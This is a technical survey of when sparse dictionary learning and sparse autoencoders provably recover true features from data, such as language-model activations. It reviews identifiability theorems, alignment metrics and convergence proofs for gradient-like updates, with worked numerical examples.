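# Can a neuron learn a true sparse feature by gradient updates? Recovery guarantees, their conditions and their limits

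## What it means for a neuron to recover a feature

Sparse feature recovery is the problem of finding a set of unknown directions from data in which each point mixes only a few of them. Researchers in neuroscience and signal processing have studied it since the 1990s under the name dictionary learning. Since about 2023, researchers have applied the same idea to the vectors of numbers that a large language model computes internally as it processes text. They hope that the unknown directions, or features, correspond to recognisable concepts. To find them, they train a small second network on these vectors by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers its error. One can ask precisely whether the weights of a neuron, a single unit in that network, end up pointing along a true feature, and for some kinds of data there are proofs.

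### The data

In a simple example, the features are three arrows of length one in a plane, v₁, v₂ and v₃, spaced 120 degrees apart counterclockwise. Each data point is a sum of some of these features with nonnegative weights. One such point is x = 2v₁ + v₃, which has coordinates of approximately (1.5, −0.87) if v₁ = (1, 0). An observer sees only the two coordinates.

The general version has n features in d dimensions. Write the features as the rows of a matrix V, the dictionary, and the weights for N data points as the rows of a matrix H, the coefficients. The data are then

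X = HV.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) uses this model with at most s nonzero entries in each row of H, all nonnegative. The number s is the sparsity, and the task is to find V from X without knowing H. In the paper's motivating example, a language model's internal vector for a sentence about a muddy footprint and a broken window mixes a direction for each concept. The entries of H are nonnegative because a negative amount of "broken window" would often mean a different or contradictory concept.

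When there are more features than dimensions, such as three features in a plane, they cannot all be perpendicular, so some overlap. This is called superposition, and dictionary learning calls such a dictionary overcomplete. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out the effect of the overlap in the 120-degree example. If only v₁ is present, with weight t, the dot products of x with the three features are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative numbers to zero gives the correct weights. If all three features are present with equal weight, they cancel and x is the zero vector, which no method can distinguish from a point with no features. Sparsity keeps such collisions rare. The sign condition matters too, because without it the point v₁ + v₃ could also be −v₂.

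Proofs usually add incoherence, the condition that any two features have small absolute cosine similarity. The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review, limits how small it can be: among n directions in d dimensions, the largest absolute cosine similarity is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). For three directions in a plane, the bound is 0.5, so the 120-degree arrangement is the best possible. For 384 directions in 100 dimensions, the bound is 0.086. Superposition is workable because high-dimensional space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions.

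### The neuron and the autoencoder

A neuron has a weight vector w and a number b, called its bias. For a data point x, it computes w·x + b and applies the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron is active when its output is above zero. Lowering the bias makes the neuron active on fewer data points, so the bias controls the activation frequency p, the share of data points where it is active. In the ideal case, w points along one feature and the neuron is active exactly when that feature is present.

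A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, trains M such neurons together to reproduce their input x. The encoder turns x into M activations, z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc). The decoder has a second vector for each neuron. It multiplies each vector by that neuron's activation, then adds the results and a bias to get x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Training lowers the squared distance between x and x̂ while keeping z sparse. The sparsity can come from a penalty on the sum of the activations (the L1 method) or from a rule that keeps only the K largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero (TopK).

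Each neuron therefore has two vectors that could be compared with a feature. Chen and colleagues tie them, up to a scale factor, so that one vector w both detects and rebuilds the feature. When the two are separate, papers differ in which they use. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares the decoder vectors with the true features, whereas *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) compares the encoder vectors. The two comparisons can give different results for the same network.

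### Measuring alignment

Only the direction of the vector matters, because its length carries no information about the feature. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that doubling a decoder vector and halving its activations leaves the output unchanged. The order of the neurons is also arbitrary. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product of w and v by the product of their lengths. The result, called the alignment, is 1 when w and v point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

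A neuron can have a high cosine with a feature and still point well away from it. A cosine of 0.99 is an angle of about 8 degrees, 0.9 is about 26 degrees, and 0.8 is about 37 degrees. At 0.9, nearly a fifth of the neuron's squared length still lies outside the feature. A neuron halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, but it has learned neither, since it responds equally to both. If the two features overlap, with a cosine of 0.28 between them, the neuron halfway between them scores even higher, at 0.8 with each. Among 384 random directions in 100 dimensions, well over a hundred pairs have a cosine of at least 0.28.

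Random weights provide a baseline for the cosine score. In 100 dimensions, a neuron with random weights typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.1 with any one feature. Its highest cosine with any of 384 random features averages about 0.3, somewhat below the 0.35 given by the standard estimate √(2 ln n / d) for n features in d dimensions. An untrained neuron is therefore already noticeably closer to one feature than to the others, and some proofs use this head start.

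To score a whole network, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, use the feature recovery rate. Pick a threshold τ. A feature counts as recovered if at least one neuron has a cosine with it of τ or more in absolute value, and the rate is the share of the n features that pass. (Korznikov and colleagues keep the sign, which is the stricter choice when coefficients are nonnegative.)

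The recovery rate can depend heavily on τ. Chen and colleagues generated data from 128 features in 42 dimensions, with 3 features active in half of the points and 20 in the other half, and trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 neurons. With τ at 0.8, the recovery rate was 100% for K = 20, 98.4% for K = 30 and 94.5% for K = 50. Raising τ to 0.9 lowered the rate only to 98.4% for K = 20, but to 24.2% for K = 30 and 23.4% for K = 50.

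K hardly matters at a threshold of 0.8, but at 0.9 the method works with K = 20 and not with K = 30. With K = 30, the best neuron for about three quarters of the features is between 26 and 37 degrees away, so whether those features count as recovered depends on how recovery is defined.

Width also raises the score. With 8,192 random neurons in 42 dimensions, each feature has a neuron at a cosine of roughly 0.55 before any training, so a low threshold in a wide network would count untrained neurons as having recovered features. A recovery rate of 0% doesn't show how close the neurons came to the threshold. Tang and colleagues set τ at 0.95 and report 0% recovery for a ReLU autoencoder with 16,000 neurons in 768 dimensions. The mean best cosine was 0.205, compared with about 0.15 for random weights, so the 0% doesn't reflect a large number of near misses.

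The recovery rate counts only features, so a network can recover all 128 features and still contain thousands of neurons that match nothing. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data, addresses this by pairing neurons and features one to one and averaging the cosine over the pairs. It also reports the share of neurons that track distinct features.

Maximum cosine similarity is computed for each neuron as its highest cosine with any vector in a reference set. On synthetic data, the reference set can be the true features. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so for language models Chen and colleagues use the neurons of a second training run with a different random seed. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) rightly treats agreement between runs as a prerequisite for recovering any ground truth, because two runs that found every feature would have found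 the same ones. But agreement doesn't prove recovery, since two runs can share a bias and agree on the same wrong directions.

### Three kinds of result

Theorems in this area prove one of three different things, and summaries often blur them.

Identifiability is a property of the data alone. It means that X admits only one dictionary, up to reordering and rescaling. It holds only under certain conditions, and co-occurrence can break it. Zhao notes that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always appear together. A result about the optimum establishes that a loss function is lowest only at the true features. A result about dynamics establishes that the weights reach the features after some number of steps, given a starting point and an update rule.

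Even if the features are identifiable from the data, an optimum of the training loss may lie elsewhere. Suppose the features are the two axes of a plane and every data point contains exactly one of them. The points then lie on two rays, and anyone who knows that s = 1 can identify the features from a plot. Now suppose an autoencoder has two ReLU neurons and reconstruction error as its only loss. Its encoder vectors are (5, 4) and (4, 5), its decoder vectors are (5, −4)/9 and (−4, 5)/9, and all its biases are zero. The point (1, 0) produces activations 5 and 4, and the decoder returns (25 − 16, −20 + 20)/9 = (1, 0). The network also reconstructs every other data point exactly. The error is zero, as it would be if the two neurons were aligned with the axes, yet every encoder and decoder vector has a cosine of only 0.78 with the nearest feature.

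Both neurons are active on every point here, so a sparsity requirement would rule this solution out, but it would not solve the problem in general. Tang and colleagues analyse a simplified loss that scores each feature in isolation and show that when neurons outnumber features, some networks reach zero loss without matching any true feature. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that SAEs in general fail to recover all the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

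Training also may not reach a good optimum even when one exists. Tang and colleagues give an example with the same two perpendicular features, two neurons, and a rule that only the more active neuron counts. Placing one neuron on each feature gives zero loss. But suppose the first neuron has encoder vector (1, 1) and decoder vector (½, ½), halfway between the features, while the second has zero weights and is never active. The loss is then 1. The reconstruction is (½, ½) for each feature, and the two errors are equal and opposite, so their contributions to the decoder gradient cancel. The encoder gradient is zero because each error is perpendicular to the decoder vector. The second neuron gets no gradient because it is inactive, so none of the weights change.

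In the same example, when the second neuron is dead and the first neuron's two vectors are equal and of length one, they can point at any angle θ between the two features without changing the loss, which is sin²θ + cos²θ = 1. The loss is therefore the same whether the first neuron aligns with one feature or a blend of both. A stationary point like this shows that training can stall, but not how often a random start leads there.

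The two failures can be hard to tell apart in experiments. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 equally frequent features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active per data point, and trained autoencoders with 3,200 neurons. BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active neurons over a batch, explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a neuron above 0.8. TopK, which fixes the number for each input, recovered 99.9% of the features on the same kind of data, so it was possible to recover them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the gap to TopK's stricter constraint, which leaves less room for alternative representations. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show whether BatchTopK's loss has its minimum in the wrong place or whether training stopped before reaching a good one.

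### What to ask of a guarantee

A theorem about dynamics can be strong or nearly trivial depending on details usually left out of the abstract, such as whether it covers a single feature or all of them. Even if each neuron were certain to learn some feature, chosen uniformly at random and independently of the other neurons, covering all 384 features would take about 2,500 neurons on average, and more if some features were more likely to be learned than others.

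The strength of a recovery guarantee also depends on where the neurons start. If a proof assumes that every neuron starts at a cosine of 0.9 with a feature, it shows only that training can refine the match, not that it can find the feature. A randomly initialized neuron has a cosine of 0.3 with some feature, and no label indicates which one.

Some proofs assume infinite data, so each update follows the exact average gradient. With a finite sample, rare features are harder to recover. If 3 of 384 features are active in each of 10,000 points, a given feature appears in only about 78 of them, and the noise from everything else in those points has to average out.

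Finally, the number of iterations means little unless we know how much computation each one takes. An iteration may use one data point or the entire data set, and it takes more computation when the network has more neurons. In the 2025 theorem of Chen and colleagues, a constant number of iterations is enough to recover every feature, but this requires a wider network, so each iteration takes more computation.

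## When sparse data determine their features, 2006 to 2026

No training method can reliably find features that the data do not determine, so recovery requires X = HV to have only one solution, up to the order and scale of the features. Without conditions on H, it has infinitely many, because replacing V with AV and H with HA⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible n × n matrix A. Some choices of A only reorder and rescale the features, which is harmless, but most blend them. Most choices also fill HA⁻¹ with nonzero entries, so limiting each row to s nonzero entries rules out most blends. Uniqueness theorems give conditions under which this limit rules out all of them.

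### Two features that always appear together

Suppose the true features are the three axes of space, v₁, v₂ and v₃, and the data points are (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (3, 3, 1). The features v₁ and v₂ always appear together with equal weights. An alternative dictionary has only two features, u = v₁ + v₂ = (1, 1, 0) and v₃. It reproduces every point exactly with at most two active features, whereas the true dictionary needs three for the last point, which the alternative writes as 3u + v₃. Any criterion that rewards sparsity therefore scores the alternative higher, even though u lies halfway between v₁ and v₂ and matches neither.

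More data of the same kind don't help. Varying the weights helps a little, since the points (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0) aren't multiples of u and so rule it out as the only feature. But those two vectors could be the features. The point (1, 1, 0), for instance, is 0.4 times the first plus 0.2 times the second. Data in which v₁ and v₂ appear separately resolve the ambiguity. If the data include (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the true dictionary describes each point with one active feature, while any other pair of directions in that plane needs two active features for at least one of the points.

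### The spark condition

The classical theorems start from the simpler requirement that a known dictionary give each data point only one sparse description. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its features that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2s, no point has two different descriptions with at most s active features each. Subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2s features that adds up to zero, so the spark would be at most 2s.

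Three arrows in a plane at 120 degrees have a spark of 3, so the condition allows only s = 1. This is why v₁ + v₃ and −v₂ can be the same point. For 384 random directions in 100 dimensions, the spark is 101, which allows s up to 50. Computing the spark of a given dictionary is hard in general, but incoherence gives a lower bound: if no two features have an absolute cosine above μ, the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. (If a weighted sum of k unit-length features is zero, its dot product with the feature that has the largest weight is also zero. The other k − 1 terms in that dot product must cancel the largest weight, and each is at most μ times as large, so k − 1 is at least 1/μ.) If μ were at the Welch bound, which is 0.086 for 384 directions in 100 dimensions, the spark would be at least 13, which allows s up to 6.

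When V is unknown, the data must also be varied enough to determine it. In *On the Uniqueness of Overcomplete Dictionaries*, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) assume that V has a spark above 2s and that the data include at least s + 1 points for every possible combination of s features, with no accidental alignments among the points. Then only one dictionary of that size and sparsity fits the data, up to the scale, sign and order of its features. For example, when s = 2, points made from the same two features lie in a plane through the origin. Three points are enough to recognise the plane, because points from different combinations don't share one by accident. Each feature lies along the line where the planes that contain it meet.

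With 384 features and s = 3, there are about 9.4 million combinations of three features, so the theorem requires about 37 million data points. With 65,536 features and the same s, it requires about 190 trillion.

In *When Can Dictionary Learning Uniquely Recover Sparse Data from Subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2015) prove uniqueness under the spark condition for several ways of generating the data. They conclude that when the conditions hold, any method that reconstructs the data exactly within the sparsity limit has found the true dictionary.

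Real data contain noise, and exact uniqueness results don't cover a dictionary that fits almost as well. In *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation of Noisy Signals*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2019) show that, for small enough noise, the error in the dictionary is at most proportional to the noise. They also show that some or all of the features remain recoverable even if the spark condition fails, if the assumed number of features is too high, or if only a polynomial number of combinations appear in the data. The combinations must still isolate the features. For example, if v₁ appears with v₂ in some points and with v₃ in others, v₁ is the only feature the two groups share. In the example with u, no group of points isolates v₁ in this way.

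### Fewer data points

Far less data is enough if there are no more features than dimensions. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, take n = d and a random H in which each entry is nonzero with a small probability. On the order of n log n data points then determine the dictionary with high probability. For 384 features, n log n is roughly 2,300.

Their argument uses the columns of the data instead of the rows. When V is square and invertible, the columns of X span the same space as the columns of H. Adding two columns of H nearly always gives a vector with more nonzero entries than either, so the sparsest vectors in that space are the columns of H. The paper turns this into a polynomial-time algorithm. The argument fails in superposition because the columns of X span only d of the n dimensions that the columns of H span, and the individual columns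 of H generally lie outside that smaller space.

In *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, Cohen and Gillis (2019) get a similar reduction in the number of data points needed, without relying on randomness. A number of points proportional to n can be enough if every point leaves out at least a fixed share of the features, say 10%, and the points are well spread over the subspaces spanned by all but one of the features. This result too requires n to be at most d.

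Gribonval and Schnass (2010) prove a weaker result in *Dictionary Identification*. Among all exact factorisations of X with unit-length features, they ask when the true one is a local minimum of the sum of absolute coefficients. For sufficiently incoherent bases (so again n = d) and random sparse coefficients, about n log n points are enough to make it one. But a local minimum has a lower sum only than nearby factorisations, so the theorem doesn't rule out a very different dictionary with an even lower sum.

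### Uniqueness up to splitting

In the June 2025 version of *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen and colleagues prove an approximate result that covers superposition and needs far fewer combinations of features. They scale each row of H to length one and assume that every feature has a length of order √d. Write D_i for the set of data points that contain feature i. The conditions are:

- Row sparsity (H1): the limit s on active features per data point stays constant as n grows.
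- Non-degeneracy (H2): the average nonzero coefficient of each feature, ‖H_{:,i}‖₁/‖H_{:,i}‖₀, stays above a positive constant.
- Low co-occurrence (H3): ρ₂ = max_{i≠j} |D_i ∩ D_j| / |D_i| is far below 1/√n.
- Incoherence (V1): |cos(v_i, v_j)| goes to zero for every pair of different features as n grows.

For 384 features, the limit 1/√n is 0.051. If each data point contains three features chosen at random, any second feature appears in about 0.5% of the points that contain a given one, well within the limit. For 65,536 features, the limit is 0.0039. Because the fraction is taken over each feature's own points, rare features are most likely to break H3. If a feature appears in 100 points and all of them also contain a second feature, ρ₂ is 1, even if the second feature appears in 10,000 points. A specific concept in text that always appears with a more general one would break H3 in this way.

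The conclusion uses a relaxed form of uniqueness called ε-identifiability. Let (H′, V′) be a rival with n′ features that gives the same data. V is ε-identifiable if, for every rival in the class considered, each true feature v_i can be assigned its own separate group of rival features and is nearly a nonnegative combination of that group. In symbols, V ≈ ΩQV′ up to scale, where Q reorders the rival features and Ω is a nonnegative block-diagonal matrix. "Nearly" means a cosine of at least 1 − ε, so ε = 0.05 permits an angle of about 18 degrees. The number of true features, n, does not have to be known in advance. If n′ = n, each group has one member and the two dictionaries nearly agree up to order and scale. If n′ is larger, the rival has split at least one feature into several, as researchers have observed in wide sparse autoencoders.

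Theorem 5.3 in that version shows that data meeting the four conditions have such a dictionary, with ε going to zero as n grows. It gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't bound the error for 384 or 65,536 features.

### Why H is nearly invertible

The proof averages all the data points that contain feature i. Each of them contains v_i, while the other features change from point to point, so the average is approximately a multiple of v_i. Written as a matrix A acting on the data, these averages give AH close to a diagonal matrix and therefore AX = (AH)V close to V, up to scale. With 384 random directions, three active at a time with equal weights, the leftover from the other features is about a tenth as long as the part along v_i. The average then has a cosine of about 0.995 with v_i. (Nobody could compute A from the data, since that would require knowing which points contain feature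 i. It exists only for the proof.)

The same averages can also be written as nonnegative combinations of rival features. The averages for two different true features are nearly perpendicular, as are the rival features themselves. If one rival feature had a large weight in both averages, their dot product would be large, because the other nonnegative weights couldn't cancel its contribution. So each rival feature can have a large weight in the average for at most one true feature, and the groups don't overlap.

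The limit of 1/√n arises because Chen and colleagues bound the sum of the squared weights in the leftover by nρ₂². The identifiability argument also works under a weaker condition on ρ₂. A row of H has length one and at most s nonzero entries, so its entries add up to at most √s, as do the weights in the average. Each weight in the leftover is at most ρ₂, so their squares add up to at most ρ₂√s. This bound goes to zero whenever ρ₂ does, however slowly, and it also works in the other steps.

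Crossing 1/√n therefore doesn't change what the data determine. Chen and colleagues interpret the threshold as a fundamental link between identifiability and learning because recovery by their algorithm falls sharply near that value on synthetic data, but that experiment is evidence only about the algorithm.

### Which dictionary counts as the true one

The definition allows feature splitting, but the theorem's conditions exclude it. If the rival dictionary also meets all the conditions, the theorem applies with the two dictionaries swapped, so each has at least as many features as the other and the numbers are equal. A rival that splits v into two perpendicular parts breaks H3, because the parts always appear together. A rival that uses one copy of v for half of the points and a second copy for the rest breaks V1. However, the proof never uses H3 for the rival, so it also covers rivals whose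 features always appear together.

If v₁ and v₂ in the example above really are separate features that always appear together with equal weights, the true dictionary breaks H3, but one that replaces them with their sum may satisfy it. Under the theorem, u would then count as the feature, and v₁ and v₂ as a splitting of it. The theorem singles out the smallest dictionary that satisfies the conditions, which need not be the one that generated the data.

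V1 also excludes some natural rivals from the comparison. Suppose v₁ and v₂ usually appear apart but sometimes appear together with equal weights. A rival could keep both and add v₁ + v₂ as an extra feature for the shared points, which would make their codes sparser. The extra feature has a cosine of about 0.71 with each of the other two, so the rival isn't in the class and the theorem doesn't cover it. Garfinkle and Hillar require only an upper bound on the rival's size.

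Chen and colleagues claim three advantages over earlier work: they need no probability model, they don't fix the number of features, and they allow any ratio of n to d. None of these is new by itself. Aharon and colleagues also need no probability model and allow n > d. Chen and colleagues' comparison with earlier work lists Cohen and Gillis as an example of probabilistic assumptions, but Cohen and Gillis's theorem is deterministic. The comparison omits Garfinkle and Hillar, who allow for an overestimated number of features.

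The main improvement over Aharon and colleagues is that far less data is needed. If every feature shares at least one point with another, H3 requires each to appear in far more than √n points. With 65,536 features and s = 3, the data set must then contain well over 5.6 million points, which is still demanding but far fewer than 190 trillion.

The 2026 conference version has no section on identifiability. Chen and colleagues keep H1 to H3 and V1 as assumptions about the data. In the appendix on formal theory, they say they will define identifiability, but they list only reordering and rescaling as ambiguities and no longer include splitting. They then define recovery instead, which requires that for each feature, some neuron has a cosine with it that approaches 1.

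### Uniqueness inside a trained classifier

These theorems all assume the model X = HV. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when a network trained on labels would produce vectors of that form. In their setting, hidden variables z generate the input through an unknown invertible function, and the label probabilities depend on z only through W\*z for some matrix W\*. If the network's representation has at least as many dimensions as the rank of W\*, then at the global minimum of the loss, the part of the representation that affects the predictions is a linear function of z, Az. The columns of A correspond to the features, and z corresponds to a row of H. With fewer dimensions, the optimum is generically nonlinear, and X = HV fails.

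Linearity does not determine which directions belong to single variables. Zhou and Klindt give two ways to determine them, one of which uses nonnegativity instead of sparsity. With this method, each neuron encodes one variable under five conditions. There are exactly as many neurons as variables, so there is no superposition. The variables follow exponential distributions within each class. Activations are nonnegative, and their total variance within classes is fixed. Finally, training reaches the optimum with the smallest mean squared activation.

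The reason is that blending positive variables raises the energy at a fixed variance, because their means add up faster than their spread. For example, an exponential variable with mean 1 has variance 1 and a mean square of 2, while an equal blend of two independent ones, scaled back to variance 1, has a mean of √2 and a mean square of 3. In ablation tests, allowing the variables to be negative substantially weakened the alignment of neurons with single variables.

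The other route covers the case of more variables than dimensions. The labels depend on a compressed version A\*z of the variables, where at most k variables are active at once and A\* has a spark above 2k. At the optimum, A maps the same vectors to zero as A\* does, so it has the same spark. Therefore, no two different z with at most k active variables give the same Az.

Zhou and Klindt's theorem proves that the sparse code is unique when A is known. That isn't enough to support their conclusion that sparse dictionary learning can recover the variables perfectly, because someone who sees only the network's activations doesn't know A. Hillar and Sommer's result could cover the case where A is unknown, but only if the data contain enough combinations of variables.

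The experiments show the same gap. Supervised sparse regression recovered z almost perfectly at every sparsity level tested. Unsupervised dictionary learning reached a mean correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when only one was active at a time, and the correlation was noticeably lower when more were active. The data determine the features when only one variable is active, as in the earlier example of points on two rays, so the shortfall in that case most likely comes from the learning algorithm.

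## Gradient-like updates from a good starting point, 2012 to 2022

Even when the data determine the features, someone still has to find them. The standard method for doing so came long before any proof that it works. In 1996, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for directions w₁, …, w_n and, for each data point x, sparse weights z₁, …, z_n that make

‖x − Σ z_i w_i‖² + S(z)

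small when summed over the data. S is a penalty on weights that aren't sparse. Their method alternates between two steps: it finds sparse weights for each data point while holding the directions fixed, then moves the directions slightly down the gradient. On patches of natural images, it learned directions that resemble the edge filters of the primary visual cortex.

If the true weights are known, the squared error is a convex function of the directions, and gradient descent reaches its minimum. But the weights and the directions are both unknown, and the joint problem isn't convex. Olshausen and Field tested their updates in experiments but didn't prove that they reach the true features.

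### Linear programs for a square dictionary

In 2012, Spielman and colleagues gave what they believed to be the first efficient algorithm with a recovery guarantee. It doesn't use gradient updates and, like their uniqueness theorem, covers only n = d. The columns of H are then the sparsest vectors in the span of the columns of X, but searching for them directly is hard, so the algorithm minimises a sum of absolute values instead:

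minimise ‖Xu‖₁ subject to r·u = 1.

The constraint rules out u = 0, and the vector r influences which column of H the program returns. If r is a data point, the program tends to return the column for the feature with the largest coefficient in that point. This works only if the largest coefficient clearly exceeds the second largest, so a better version sets r to the sum of two data points. When the two points share a feature, its two coefficients can add up to a clear maximum. The algorithm solves the program for many choices of r and keeps the n sparsest independent results.

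If the coefficients are random and symmetric around zero and there is no noise, the algorithm finds every feature with high probability from about n² log² n data points. For n = 384 features, that is about 5.2 million points, while uniqueness requires only n log n, or about 2,300. Spielman and colleagues conjecture that n log n is enough for the algorithm too. The algorithm works with an average of up to order √n active features per point. Above order √(n log n), a blend of features has a smaller sum of absolute values than any single feature, so the program returns the blend.

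Their simulations, with 10 to 60 features, also included two popular alternating methods, K-SVD and online dictionary learning. Both sometimes got stuck in local optima, even on fairly sparse problems and with five random starts each per trial. So the missing guarantee for alternating methods reflected actual failures as well as a gap in proof technique. Still, *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2015) states that the simple heuristics far outperform the provable algorithms of the time in speed, data requirements and quality, and gives this as a reason to analyse the heuristics themselves.

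### The threshold-and-update loop

Arora and colleagues allow more features than dimensions, as long as n is at most a constant multiple of d. They simplify the alternating method to a loop with two steps:

1. For each data point x and each i, compute w_i·x. If its absolute value exceeds C/2, set z_i = w_i·x, and otherwise set z_i = 0. Here C is a lower bound on the absolute value of a nonzero coefficient.
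2. Add to each w_i the average of sgn(z_i)(x − Σ_j z_j w_j) over the data, multiplied by a learning rate η.

The factor sgn(z_i) is 1, −1 or 0, so w_i moves according to the reconstruction error on the points where neuron i is active. (The paper's listing of the algorithm has the opposite sign in step 2, which would push w_i away from the feature. Its proof uses the sign given here.)

If w_i is close to v_i and the features are nearly perpendicular, w_i·x is approximately the true coefficient h_i plus interference from the other active features. When this interference is small compared with C, thresholding identifies exactly the active features and their signs.

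In step 2, Arora and colleagues assume that the coefficients have mean zero and are pairwise independent once the active features are fixed. The contributions of the other coefficients then cancel on average, and the expected update adds

η p_i q_i (v_i − (w_i·v_i) w_i − e_i)

to w_i. Here q_i is the share of data points that contain feature i, and p_i is the average absolute value of its coefficient in those points. If w_i has length one, v_i − (w_i·v_i) w_i is the part of v_i perpendicular to w_i, so adding it turns w_i towards v_i.

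The remaining term is a bias caused by the other neurons:

e_i = Σ_{j≠i} (q_ij/q_i)(w_j·v_i) w_j,

where q_ij is the share of points that contain both features. When neuron j is active at the same time as neuron i, it reconstructs a little of v_i and removes it from the error that trains neuron i. The ratio q_ij/q_i is the co-occurrence that Chen and colleagues later limit in condition H3. In the model of Arora and colleagues it is of order s/n, which keeps the length of e_i at order s/d or below.

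### Why the error shrinks geometrically

The convergence proof depends on one condition on the update. Drop the index i and write the update as w⁺ = w − ηg. The condition is that, for positive constants α and β and a small slack ε,

g·(w − v) ≥ α‖w − v‖² + β‖g‖² − ε.

Without the slack, this means the step −g makes an acute angle with the direction from w to v. The α term requires progress at least proportional to the remaining distance, and the β term prevents g from being so long that the step overshoots. The slack allows for a bias like e_i.

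Expanding the square and applying the condition gives

‖w⁺ − v‖² = ‖w − v‖² − 2η g·(w − v) + η²‖g‖²
≤ (1 − 2αη)‖w − v‖² − η(2β − η)‖g‖² + 2ηε.

If η is at most 2β, the term with ‖g‖² is zero or negative and can be dropped. After t steps from a start w₀, the squared distance is therefore at most

(1 − 2αη)^t ‖w₀ − v‖² + ε/α.

The first part shrinks geometrically, and the second is a floor set by the bias. The proof doesn't use a loss function, so g doesn't have to be the gradient of anything. Arora and colleagues interpret the loop as approximate gradient descent on the convex function we would have if H were known.

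Suppose the slack is zero and the squared distance shrinks by a tenth per step. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so it is 0.1 at a cosine of 0.95 and 0.02 at a cosine of 0.99. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 requires 0.9^t ≤ 0.2, which takes 16 steps. Reaching 0.999 takes another 22. If the bias instead adds 0.001 to the squared distance at every step, the floor is 0.01. The bound then guarantees a cosine of 0.99 after 21 steps, but never one above 0.995.

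To check the condition for the loop, write its expected update as

g = p q ((w − v) − (1 − w·v) w + e).

The first term points in exactly the right direction. The second has length 1 − w·v. When w has length one, this is half the squared distance between w and v, so the second term becomes negligible close to the feature. The proof requires its length to be at most a quarter of that distance, which is true whenever the cosine between w and v is above 0.875.

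The constant α is of order s/n because each feature appears in about that share of the data. A learning rate of order n/s offsets this, so the squared error shrinks at each step by a constant factor that doesn't depend on the number of features.

### What the guarantee requires

Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between two features. Apart from the assumptions on the coefficients, the main conditions are:

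- Start: each w_i is within a distance of order 1/log d of its own feature v_i. The matrix of all the errors must also have a spectral norm at most twice that of V.
- Sparsity: s is at most of order 1/(μ log d).
- Dictionary: the spectral norm of V is at most of order √(n/d), so that the features don't crowd into a few directions.
- Data: each step uses about ns fresh data points, up to logarithmic factors.

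In 100 dimensions, 1/log d is 0.22, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.98. The theorem requires a small fraction of 1/log d, so the starting weights must be even closer to the features. This is much stricter than the cosine of 0.875 that the direction of the update needs, because when the weights are too far from the features, interference pushes neurons over the threshold on the wrong points. Random weights are much too far away, and the starting weights must also give every feature its own neuron.

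The result still improved on earlier analyses of alternating methods for overcomplete dictionaries. According to Arora and colleagues, those analyses assumed a starting distance that shrinks like a power of 1/d, where the problem is essentially convex. Earlier algorithms also needed at least on the order of n² data points. With 384 features and s = 3, n² is about 147,000, while ns is 1,152, enough for each feature to appear about nine times. Constants and logarithms raise the real requirement above ns, but it still grows much more slowly with n than n² does.

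The sparsity limit is within a logarithmic factor of about 1/(2μ), the level at which incoherence alone guarantees a unique sparse code. That factor matters for small problems. Among 384 random directions in 100 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine is around 0.42. With the unstated constant set to 1, the limit on s is then about 0.5, which excludes even one active feature per point. Even if the cosines were at the Welch bound of 0.086, the limit would be 2.5. The theorem describes how the requirements grow in high dimensions, and it gives no guarantee for a synthetic test of this size.

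### Removing the error floor

With unlimited data, the loop converges until the distance to each feature is of order s/d. With the finite samples in the theorem, the remaining distance is of order √(s/d). For s = 3 and d = 100, again with constants of 1, these distances are 0.03 and 0.17, or cosines of 0.9995 and 0.985. The difference would hardly matter to a user who only wants to know which concept a neuron represents. It matters more for exact recovery, because when the features overlap, the bias e_i remains even if every w_i is exactly right.

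Arora and colleagues remove this bias by changing the vectors used to reconstruct the data. When they update w_i, they first remove from every other w_j its component along w_i. The resulting vector w̃_j is perpendicular to w_i, so

w̃_j·v_i = w̃_j·(v_i − w_i).

The other neurons' share of v_i now shrinks along with the error in w_i, instead of staying constant. The new floor is smaller than any fixed power of 1/d, but the algorithm needs a separate set of decoding vectors for each feature. The proof for this version uses exact averages, and the paper asserts without proof that a polynomial number of data points would be enough.

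They also analyse a modified version of Olshausen and Field's 1996 rule, which weights the reconstruction error by z_i instead of the sign of z_i. If it uses the same threshold step and starts similarly close to the true features, it is guaranteed to converge geometrically to a comparable average error per feature. The proof requires a limit on how often three features occur together. It also adds a projection after each step to keep the weights near their starting values, though this may not be needed in practice.

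### Finding the start from pairs of data points

A good start can come from the data. Take two data points a and b, and compute a weighted average over fresh data points x:

M = average of (a·x)(b·x) xxᵀ.

Suppose a and b share exactly one feature, v_i. If x also contains v_i, a·x and b·x are both likely to be large, and the sign of their product doesn't depend on the sign of h_i. If x shares a feature only with a, b·x is small and the contribution of x to M largely averages out. M is therefore close to a multiple of v_i v_iᵀ, and its top singular vector, the direction M stretches most, is close to v_i up to sign.

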